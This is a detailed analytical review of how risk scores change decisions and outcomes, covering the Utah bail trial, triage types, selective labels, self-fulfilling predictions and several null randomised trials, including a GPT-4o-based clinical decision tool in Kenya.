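The two groups in the identity need separate counts because their effects can cancel. Suppose doctors had also been treating 60 unflagged patients because of something the score leaves out, such as how ill they looked, and stop when they see the low scores. If each of these patients' risk rises from 15% to 20%, the ward has three extra events, which offset the three it averted. The gate has changed the treatment of 120 patients, helping some and harming others, but the event rate is still 10.0%.

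In the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests, a risk score changed judges' decisions only slightly. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about criminal history to grade the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Local rules turn these grades into a recommendation. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Even with the score, they set cash bail in about seven of every ten cases in which the recommendation favoured release.

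The tables in Imai and colleagues imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the score were rearrested for a new crime within two years, compared with about 17% in the group with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. By the identity, even if release raised a defendant's risk of rearrest by ten points, releasing an extra 5% of defendants would raise the overall rate by only half a point, which may be why the gap was small. The trial also can't show how many decisions changed in each direction. Some judges may have set bail because of a high score, and the rise of 5.3 points is the net change.

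### Better predictions or more action

When a score has a disappointing effect, developers usually try to make it more accurate. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares this with helping more people. Its prediction-access ratio divides the gain from slightly widening a programme by the gain from slightly improving its predictions. If the two improvements cost the same and the ratio is above 1, the money should go to widening the programme. The ratio is almost always larger for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as finding a job, than for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies the same ratio to screening programmes with limited places. If the ratio is above 2, planners should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions.

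Some scores reach people who have no particular action to take. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a score that estimated each pupil's risk of dropping out of school. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department said the predictions could lead to critical interventions, but it gave schools no guidelines on how to act on them and did not systematically record what the schools did. Without those records, nobody can estimate either factor in the identity, even with a more accurate score.

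### High risk and high benefit

A risk score estimates what will happen to a patient if nobody acts. The benefit of acting also depends on what will happen if somebody does. Imai and colleagues separate the two by sorting people into four types according to both possible outcomes. Their names for the types come from the bail setting, where the action is cash bail and the event is a rearrest:

- **Safe:** no rearrest under either decision.
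- **Preventable:** a rearrest only if the judge releases the defendant without bail.
- **Hopeless:** a rearrest under either decision.
- **Backlash:** a rearrest only if the judge sets bail, perhaps because a spell in jail costs the defendant a job.

A triage score gives the probability of each type for a person with characteristics x:

s(y₀, y₁ | x) = Pr(Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁ | x)

The decision-maker assigns a utility u to each decision d for each type and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility:

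choose d to maximise Σ u(d, y₀, y₁) × s(y₀, y₁ | x), summed over the four types

An ordinary risk score is the probability of the preventable type plus that of the hopeless type, since both have the event if nobody acts. Acting reduces risk by the probability of the preventable type minus that of the backlash type. Only the preventable type counts toward both quantities. An example with two hypothetical patients, where the decision is about treatment instead of bail, shows how much the two quantities can differ.

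| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 57% | 79% |
| Preventable | 5% | 15% |
| Hopeless | 35% | 5% |
| Backlash | 3% | 1% |
| Risk without the action | 40% | 20% |
| Reduction in risk from acting | 2 points | 14 points |

A gate with a threshold of 30% would lead the doctor to treat A and not B. If the event does 1 unit of harm and the action does c units, acting is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of the event by more than c. When c is 0.1, the doctor should treat B and not A, which is the opposite of the choice under the gate.

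Imai and colleagues show that deciding by risk alone means giving bail the same utility whether or not a rearrest follows. In their main set-up, this means that a rearrest after bail counts as no loss. Few judges would endorse that assumption, but it is built into a gate that uses only a risk score.

Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so no dataset can show who belongs to which type. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each utility to be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the outcome that occurred and one that depends on the outcome that would have occurred under the other decision. The average utility then depends on the risk with the action and the risk without it, both of which can be estimated from data. The last row of the table shows the difference between those risks, so a doctor who had both estimates would not need the four types.

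The second part of the utility can express regret, for instance over setting bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. When Imai and colleagues reanalysed the Utah trial, they varied the weight given to this regret, to the harm of bail and to the harm of a crime after bail. Whether judges did better with the score or without it depended on these weights, and for some combinations the data could not show which was better. A high weight on the harm of bail favoured the score, because judges who saw it released more people. The trial can't show which weights are right. The team analysed decisions that judges had already made and did not build a working triage score.

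The difference between high risk and high benefit is clearest when the action does not address the cause of the risk. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* modelled choosing Chinese adults for statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, either by their risk or by their expected benefit. Among people aged 40 to 60, those selected only by the risk rule had an average systolic blood pressure of 165 and an LDL level of 2.4 mmol/L, compared with 145 and 4.0 for those selected only by the benefit rule. The first group's risk came largely from blood pressure, which statins are not meant to treat. The study was a simulation that assumed, rather than observed, the relation between cholesterol and benefit.

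A large experiment outside medicine showed that the people at highest risk may not be the ones an intervention helps most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used trials in which the City University of New York sent randomly chosen students texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. The messages raised the share of students who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Using a limited budget to target the students least likely to file did very poorly, because the messages worked best on students with middling chances, who needed only a small push. The paper's preferred rule got about 75% of the benefit by messaging half of the students. However, filing on time is a process measure and the priority deadline was not binding, so the experiment shows who responded to the messages but not who ended up with more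 money.

### When risk is a fair guide to benefit

Many clinicians would reply that treating the patients at highest risk usually works. If a drug prevents a quarter of events at every level of risk, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and a 4% risk by one. Statisticians call this risk magnification. Clinicians can use it without any knowledge of the four types, and many guidelines depend on it when they reserve expensive or risky treatments for high-risk patients.

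*Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* reanalysed the ALL-IN trial, which compared coordinated care for an irregular heartbeat with usual care. Under usual care, 4.6% of the lowest-risk quarter of patients died, compared with 31.0% of the highest-risk quarter. Coordinated care had about the same relative effect at every level of risk, so the absolute reduction in deaths was 3.3 percentage points in the lowest quarter, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 12.0 points in the highest.

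The argument depends on a constant risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Many analyses instead assume a constant odds ratio, which is the odds of the event with treatment divided by the odds without it. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two assumptions give similar results when the risk is low and very different results when it is high.

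| Risk without treatment | Reduction if the risk ratio is always 0.75 | Reduction if the odds ratio is always 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 8.8 points |
| 80% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 95% | 23.8 points | 2.0 points |

If a treatment has the same odds ratio for every patient, those at intermediate risk gain most. Athey and colleagues found that a model of this kind fitted the students in their study well. Most clinical scores deal with risks well below 50%, where benefit rises with risk, but scores for mortality in intensive care often deal with higher risks.

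Side effects also change the pattern. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* points out that even a little harm from treatment can make the net relative benefit vary with risk. Patients below a certain risk are then better off without the treatment, as with the heart attack drug in the previous section.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, allow a broader test. They reviewed 31 analyses that had sorted trial patients by predicted risk and looked at the treatment's effect in each group. In 23 of these, the original authors reported that the effect varied with risk:

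- In 13, only the absolute benefit varied, as risk magnification predicts.
- In 5, the relative benefit was also larger at high risk, so risk was an even better guide.
- In 3, only patients in the middle of the range benefited.
- In 2, only those at the lowest risk did.

Risk therefore pointed in the right direction in 18 of the 23 analyses. This supports the clinicians' reply well, but the review covered only analyses that cited a particular set of guidelines. Those guidelines recommend this method mainly for trials with a positive overall result, so the count mostly leaves out treatments that don't work on average.

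The exceptions matter for gates because they tend to involve very sick patients. In a heart failure trial, implanted defibrillators reduced deaths mainly among patients in the third and fourth quintiles of risk. Among patients hospitalized with COVID-19, full-dose heparin helped the 60% at lower risk and appeared to harm the 30% at highest risk. Selby and colleagues suggest that extremely high scores partly reflect irreversible disease or other causes of death that the treatment can't prevent, which would put most of these patients in the "hopeless" category of triage scores.

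Studies that include only readmitted patients can make targeting by risk look less useful than it is. In *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* (Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 300 readmissions at a Swiss hospital group. The odds that a readmission was potentially preventable were 6.6 times as high in the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk as in the third with the highest. Because the study included only patients who had come back, these odds don't reflect how often each group is readmitted, and average predicted risk was 3.2% in the low third and 18.7% in the high third. If 80% of low-risk readmissions were preventable, the odds ratio would put the high-risk figure at 38%. Every 100 discharges would then lead to about 2.6 preventable readmissions among low-risk patients and 7.1 among high-risk patients. The finding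 helps a quality manager choose which files to read, as the researchers intended, but it gives no reason to move help away from high-risk patients.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To estimate the benefit of acting, evaluators need outcomes both with the action and without it, but hospital records contain only the outcome of what the staff did. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart attacks from electrocardiograms, traces a closely related problem in medicine to 1983. Doctors establish a firm diagnosis only in patients they choose to test, so a score's measured accuracy depends partly on which patients they chose.

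In the 1,000-patient example, the 180 flagged patients already on treatment had 56 events. If treatment prevents a quarter of events, they would have had about 75 without it. A developer who trained a score on these records would estimate their risk at 31%, but their risk without treatment would be about 41%. If doctors stopped treating such patients because of the lower figure, about 19 more of them would have the event.

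More data of the same kind won't show what would have happened to the people a model rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who sees outcomes only for accepted applicants. In one of its examples, every model under consideration accepts the same type of applicant, and all the accepted applicants have the same outcome. The records look flawless but contain no outcomes for the applicants the models reject. An AI monitor that blocks commands creates the same gap, because a blocked command never runs.

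Investigators can fill the gap with assumptions, usually that the decision was as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if the judge saw something that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then yield only a range of possible values. Utah is an unusually favourable case because Imai and colleagues obtained the files that the judges had read, including the arresting officers' written statements. Few hospitals could match this, because doctors notice much at the bedside that never enters the record.

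When a treatment decision leaves a brain-injured patient's potential for recovery unknown, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes asking experts what would probably have happened otherwise. It applies ordinary accuracy measures only to cases whose outcome is certain and evaluates the rest against the experts' guesses. This is better than leaving those patients out, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decisions.

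### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a score guides treatment, it affects the data later used to judge it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when a score can harm patients and still look accurate. They call a score self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the old policy.

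Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage disease and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would.

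Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival when tumours grow slowly.

| | Slow-growing tumours: survivors | Fast-growing tumours: survivors | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everybody gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 | 0.71 |

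Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups and made them easier to tell apart. A committee that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

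A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Whom doctors treat under the gate | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
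| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row describes the typical early-warning score. If the treatment works, high-risk patients have fewer events and their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the score seems to get worse. A hospital might then withdraw a gate that was preventing events. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain poor results like those Wong and colleagues reported for the first Epic sepsis model. This is only a possibility, because a low AUC can occur either when the score has failed or when its flags have prevented events.

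Calibration has a similar problem. If a score is well calibrated both before and after deployment, the event rate at each level of predicted risk has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this can happen only if treatment stayed the same or changed only for patients in whom it had no effect. A gate that improves outcomes must therefore make its score less well calibrated. In the 1,000-patient example, the event rate among flagged patients falls from 26.7% to 25.7%, so the score now slightly overestimates their risk. According to the same paper, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI nevertheless concentrates on predictive performance.

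These results apply to a deliberately simple setting, with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy of treating either everybody or nobody, so the table is not a reliable guide for a ward where doctors were already treating 180 of 300 flagged patients. The paper recommends the table only for checking past deployments that lacked a proper evaluation. It used no patient data, so it can't show how often such harm occurs.

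In practice, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer who have a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that threshold. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out, because none of them would receive it.

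*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can block learning even when it harms nobody. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction changes only the manner of death. But the record looks the same as that of a patient who died after withdrawal but could have recovered, and both deaths seem to confirm the score. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that developers retraining a model give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback, but it can't show what would have happened without those predictions, and the more consistently doctors follow a score, the fewer uninfluenced cases remain to learn from.

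## Trials in which the score did not help patients

The effect identity implies that a gate does little for patients if it changes few decisions or leads to a weak treatment. Six randomised trials of risk scores and similar tools found no clear improvement in patient outcomes. In three, staff acted much as before. In the other three, staff gave more preventive drugs, did more procedures early or wrote better-rated treatment plans, but patients did not measurably benefit.

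A null result means that a trial did not detect an effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and after a null result it often includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm.

### Five readings of a null result

A trial can produce a null result for at least five reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, a hospital should change how it presents the flags if staff ignored them, but it needs a better drug if staff responded to every flag with one that doesn't work.

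| Reading | What happened | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak action | Staff gave the added treatment, but it does little for these patients | Trials in similar patients in which the treatment worked |
| Few changes | Most patients got the treatment they would have had anyway | A large difference between the groups in what staff did |
| Rare outcome | The gate helped, but the trial had too few events to show it | Many events and a narrow confidence interval |
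| Offsetting harm | Some patients gained and others lost | Direct measurements that show no harm to patients who lost treatment or had unnecessary treatment |
| Short follow-up | The benefit came after the trial stopped counting | An action that works quickly, or an outcome that can occur only early |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same trial. It is easiest to check whether the score changed little of what staff did, because process measures record their actions. It is hardest to check whether harm to some patients offset the benefit to others, because an overall event rate doesn't show who gained and who lost.

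### Trials in which staff carried on as before

REVEAL-HF, published in 2022, covered 3,124 people hospitalized with heart failure in one US health system. For about half of them, the electronic record showed clinicians the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year, without recommending a treatment. Of the patients whose clinicians saw the risk, 38.9% died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% of the others. Clinicians who saw the risk did not prescribe noticeably more heart failure drugs.

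The lack of benefit is best explained by clinicians making few changes to treatment. The outcome was not rare, with more than 1,200 events, and a year is long enough for effective heart failure drugs to prevent some deaths. Because clinicians didn't treat high-risk patients more intensively, the trial can't show whether doing so would help them. COACH, a Canadian heart failure trial that tied its score to a decision about admission, had a better result.

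MARS-ED tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* reports that the score had achieved AUCs of 0.88 to 0.98 in three other hospitals.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a medical news report, describes a trial in the emergency department of Maastricht's university hospital, in the Netherlands, that randomly assigned 1,303 adults to standard care with or without the RISKINDEX score. RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own impressions and 0.65 to 0.75 for three standard scores. But doctors who saw the score changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Forty-five patients died in each group.

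The score differed from what the doctors expected in about half of cases (higher in 26.6%, lower in 24.6%), so agreement with their own estimates does not explain why they ignored it. But a case is discordant only if the surprising score warrants a different action. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk of death is 15% rather than 8% may still want the same antibiotics and the same bed.

Doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. This order makes changes to the plan easy to count, and that count is the protocol's measure of clinical impact. The order may also have made changes less likely, since people tend to stick to their plans. Showing the score earlier might have more effect, but would make it harder to tell which decisions the score had changed.

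MARS-ED was a non-inferiority trial, but that design can't show much about a score that hardly anybody acts on. The score changed one plan in 644, so it had almost no way to make outcomes worse.

### The GRACE gate in English hospitals

The third trial in which decisions hardly changed tested the GRACE score for acute coronary syndrome. *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) describes UKGRIS, which enrolled 3,050 patients at 42 English hospitals that had not been using the score routinely. Some hospitals calculated a GRACE score for each patient and followed the matching guidelines, while others continued with usual care. The investigators randomised hospitals rather than patients because doctors who used the score for one patient might also treat the next patient differently.

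The trial had two main measures. The first was how many of 11 guideline-recommended items of care each patient received, such as aspirin, angiography and cardiac rehabilitation. The second was the time to a cardiac event, which included cardiovascular death, a heart attack, a new admission for heart failure and any other cardiovascular readmission. The rates for both measures were very different from those the investigators had used to plan the trial.

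| | Planned, usual care | Observed, usual care | Planned, with GRACE | Observed, with GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended care received | 95% | 75.3% | 98% | 77.3% |
| Cardiac event within 12 months | 13% | 36.2% | 10.4% | 34.0% |

Hospitals were omitting a quarter of recommended care. The planners had expected them to omit almost none, which would have left the score little to improve. Hospitals were already prescribing aspirin to 95% of eligible patients and statins to 93%, so most of the missing care was in procedures, heart scans and rehabilitation.

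Events were nearly three times as common as assumed in the trial's design, mainly because about a third of patients had a cardiovascular readmission within a year. Only 3.3% of patients in GRACE hospitals and 3.5% in usual-care hospitals died of cardiovascular causes. Rare events therefore don't explain the lack of benefit on the combined outcome, although they could explain it for deaths.

The items of care that changed most, or that depended most on the score, show why so little happened:

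| Care received by eligible patients | GRACE hospitals | Usual-care hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography within 24 hours | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Angiography within 72 hours | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| Test of heart function | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| Cardiac rehabilitation | 66.3% | 52.1% |

Angiography within 24 hours is the main action a high GRACE score is meant to trigger. The one-percentage-point difference among the 311 eligible patients amounts to about three extra early procedures in the 1,440 patients at GRACE hospitals. Even if each procedure had prevented an event, the overall event rate would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

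Gale and colleagues suggest that doctors doubted the benefit of early angiography and may have overridden the score. That would fit European cardiologists' later decision to weaken their recommendation. The doctors' doubts could also have been justified, in which case early angiography itself may have had little benefit. UKGRIS can't test this because too few patients in either group had the procedure early.

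The totals of 77.3% and 75.3% combine two larger differences in opposite directions. Patients in GRACE hospitals got more rehabilitation and fewer heart function tests. The trial had only 38 groups of hospitals, so a few that rarely refer patients to rehabilitation could produce a gap like this, and it isn't clear how much of either difference the score caused. If it caused both, some harm could have offset some benefit.

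The trial also cannot rule out a benefit that takes longer than a year to appear, since rehabilitation and drugs to prevent further heart attacks both work slowly. Gale and colleagues planned to follow the patients for 24 months. They found that patients with a raised troponin level received more of the recommended care in GRACE hospitals, but this was one of at least nine subgroup comparisons, and with that many, one can easily show a difference by chance.

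### Preventive drugs and nausea in Utrecht

Many patients feel sick or vomit after a general anaesthetic, and anaesthetists can prevent some cases with drugs or by giving the anaesthetic through a vein. A trial at Utrecht's university hospital in 2006 and 2007 tested a score that estimates the risk of nausea or vomiting within 24 hours of surgery. The score uses seven facts, including age, sex, smoking and type of surgery, and had a modest AUC of 0.68.

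The investigators randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, to see the score or not. The score group saw each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation, attended teaching sessions and later received feedback on their own results. But the screen didn't recommend how many preventive treatments to give. The main analysis left out anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients and covered 11,613 patients.

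Nausea or vomiting affected 41% of patients in the score group and 43% under usual care (adjusted odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.1). Preventive treatment seemed to double (rate ratio 2.0), so people often cite the trial as a case in which patients got more treatment but were no better off.

The rise is much smaller in the raw counts. The table gives the average number of preventive treatments per patient, calculated from the trial's percentages, for four of the ten risk groups and for all patients.

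| Predicted risk | Treatments per patient, usual care | Treatments per patient, with score | Nausea, usual care | Nausea, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% (lowest tenth) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% (highest tenth) | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

Anaesthetists who saw the score gave about 14% more preventive treatment across all patients, and about 50% more to the tenth of patients at highest risk. The ratio of 2.0 does not describe the average patient. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect grows with predicted risk, and it appears to apply to patients at the extreme top of the scale.

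The investigators planned the trial on the assumption that each preventive treatment averts a quarter of cases. If so, the extra treatment across the ten risk groups should have lowered the overall rate by about two percentage points. The null result is consistent with that estimate, since the observed difference was also two points, although part of it reflects the slightly lower average risk of patients in the score group. The investigators had planned for a ten-point drop because they expected anaesthetists to give high-risk patients more than one extra treatment.

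The best-supported explanation is that the score changed few treatment decisions. Anaesthetists under usual care were already giving the highest-risk patients about four times as much preventive treatment as the lowest-risk patients, so they had identified most of these patients without the score. Anaesthetists who saw the score rarely gave more than two treatments, even to patients at very high risk.

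A rare outcome cannot explain the lack of benefit, since more than 40% of patients had nausea. Neither can short follow-up, because nurses asked about nausea for the full 24 hours that the outcome covered. Offsetting harm can explain very little of it. Low-risk patients got slightly less treatment when anaesthetists saw the score, but on the same assumption that would have added only about 0.1 points to the overall nausea rate. Side effects could have harmed some patients, and the investigators did not actively look for them, but such harm would not hide a fall in nausea.

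The treatments may also have been weaker than expected, but the data are inconclusive. In the highest-risk tenth, half an extra treatment per patient should have cut nausea by about nine points, but it fell by only one. In the next tenth it fell by six, slightly more than expected. Both groups were small, so chance could have affected these results. Many earlier drug trials had enrolled selected high-risk patients, such as women having keyhole surgery, so the drugs may do less for a typical surgical patient.

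The same research group then added a specific treatment recommendation to the risk shown on the anaesthetist's screen. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 surgical inpatients before and after this change. Patients identified as higher-risk got an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs. The odds ratio for nausea or vomiting was 0.60 (interval 0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 for high-risk patients.

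If the rate of nausea had started at 43%, as in the first trial, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower it to about 31%. An average of half an extra drug per patient, with each drug preventing a quarter of cases, would lower it only to about 37%. The confidence interval includes that smaller effect. The second study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods, such as in surgical technique or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the difference.

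It nonetheless supports the view that the first trial failed mainly because too little treatment changed. In that trial, only the highest-risk tenth of patients got an average of half an extra treatment each. A hospital that already calculates the risk can also add a recommended action at little expense. The drawback is greater drug use, since Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital that wants to eliminate postoperative nausea must accept more liberal use of the drugs.

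### Early procedures in Australia

AGRIS, an earlier trial of GRACE in 24 Australian hospitals, is a clearer example of a score changing what doctors did without improving patients' outcomes. *Objective risk assessment vs standard care for acute coronary syndromes* explains why researchers expected the score to help. Doctors were more likely to give recommended hospital care, including early angiography, to lower-risk patients. They seemed to underestimate the danger from the heart condition and overestimate the danger from the procedure. Correcting those estimates should have moved treatment towards the patients who needed it most.

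AGRIS enrolled 2,318 patients at hospitals randomised either to use a tool that estimated cardiac and bleeding risk or to continue usual care. Gale and colleagues report that hospitals using the tool gave more patients early invasive treatment, meaning angiography and any procedure to open an artery, but did not improve other aspects of care. Cardiac events did not fall, and the investigators stopped the trial early because the tool was not proving effective.

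In the Australian trial, the action most closely tied to the score did become more common, so it is less convincing than in UKGRIS to say that the score failed to help because it changed few treatment decisions. But the trial also included patients with ST elevation, who in some health systems get an emergency procedure whatever their score. If the Australian hospitals did the same, the score could change early treatment for only some of the enrolled patients.

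A plausible explanation is that acting on a high GRACE score helps little, because the score doesn't single out the patients whom a wait would harm. Short follow-up is an unlikely explanation, since most of the benefit of avoiding a wait should appear soon after admission. The trial can't rule out that harm from the procedures, such as bleeding, offset any benefit.

The decision to stop AGRIS early also does not rule out a small benefit. Investigators may reasonably stop a trial that seems unlikely to succeed, to save effort and money, but they then have fewer events to estimate the effect from. Hospitals have reason not to expect a large benefit after AGRIS, but the trial does not show whether a better-chosen group of patients would gain from early procedures.

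### Better-rated plans in Kenyan clinics

The largest recent trial of this kind tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, rather than a conventional score. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the tool reads the entries and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also rates the level of concern as green, yellow or red. A red alert works much like a flag, and officers may ignore it.

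The investigators randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from a combined list of events. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without the tool (2.0%).

Those percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests a benefit. They probably differ because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance can hide a benefit in the raw totals. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and officers, and the estimates favoured the tool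 at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is still compatible with no effect.

Reviewers who did not know which officers had used the tool rated 2,000 visits. They were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71) appropriate when the officer had used it. But the reviewers saw only the written record. A tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve these ratings without changing the care patients receive, even when reviewers are blinded.

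More direct measures of care differed little between the groups. Among patients with a high fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the other group got antibiotics. Officers in the AI group did not prescribe malaria drugs more accurately, diagnose more malnutrition or start more patients on treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients, but together they show little sign of a broad change in treatment.

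Some of the effect may have been lost because officers often didn't act fully on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial doesn't show how many treatment failures officers could have prevented by following good advice fully.

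An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025), had more encouraging results. It compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without an almost identical tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found that officers who used the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These error rates are process measures of how well officers made decisions, while the trial measured whether their patients recovered, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

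A tool can reduce treatment errors without improving patients' outcomes enough for a trial to detect. Suppose, very generously, that every treatment failure results from a treatment error and that the tool prevents 13% of those errors. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more after allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same officer. If only a third of failures resulted from errors, the tool would prevent fewer than one failure per 1,000 patients.

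The Kenyan data are therefore least able to rule out a rare outcome as the explanation. It is also plausible that the clinicians' actions had little effect, because many patients who come to a primary care clinic would recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, makes this point about conditions that resolve on their own. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, so the tool had less to correct than it might have elsewhere.

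The short follow-up is a weaker explanation for the lack of benefit than it seems. Treating high blood pressure or diabetes prevents harm over years, which 14 days of follow-up would miss, but a delayed benefit from treatment would require more patients in the AI group to start it. Among adults, 23 in the AI group and 36 in the other group started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, and 24 and 25, respectively, started treatment for diabetes. Other delayed benefits remain possible, such as fewer repeat visits or better continuity of care.

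The tool may also have caused harm that offset any benefit. The experts judged 4% of the red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though the investigators attributed no serious harm to the tool. The clearest gain was financial, as spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient while running the language model cost 4 cents. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning such a system is higher, and they calculated the saving only after the trial had ended.

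### What the confidence intervals still allow

The next table shows the uncertainty in five of the trials as events per 100 patients. The limits for four of them are approximate, because those for REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED come from the raw counts and those for UKGRIS and Utrecht come from applying the published ratios to the usual-care rate.

| Trial | Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Largest benefit in the interval | Largest harm in the interval |
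|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | Death within a year or readmission within 30 days | 39.3% | 38.9% | 3.8 fewer | 3.0 more |
| MARS-ED | Death within 31 days | 6.8% | 7.0% | 2.6 fewer | 2.9 more |
| UKGRIS | Cardiac event within 12 months | 36.2% | 34.0% | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Utrecht | Nausea or vomiting within 24 hours | 43% | 41% | 3 fewer | 2 more |
| AI Consult | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.3 fewer | 0.1 more |

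UKGRIS has the widest interval even though it recorded many events. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar care and outcomes, so 3,050 patients randomised in 38 groups provide less information than 3,050 randomised individually. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 13% to 10.4%, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.79. The observed hazard ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.68 to 1.16), so the trial did not rule out a benefit of that size.

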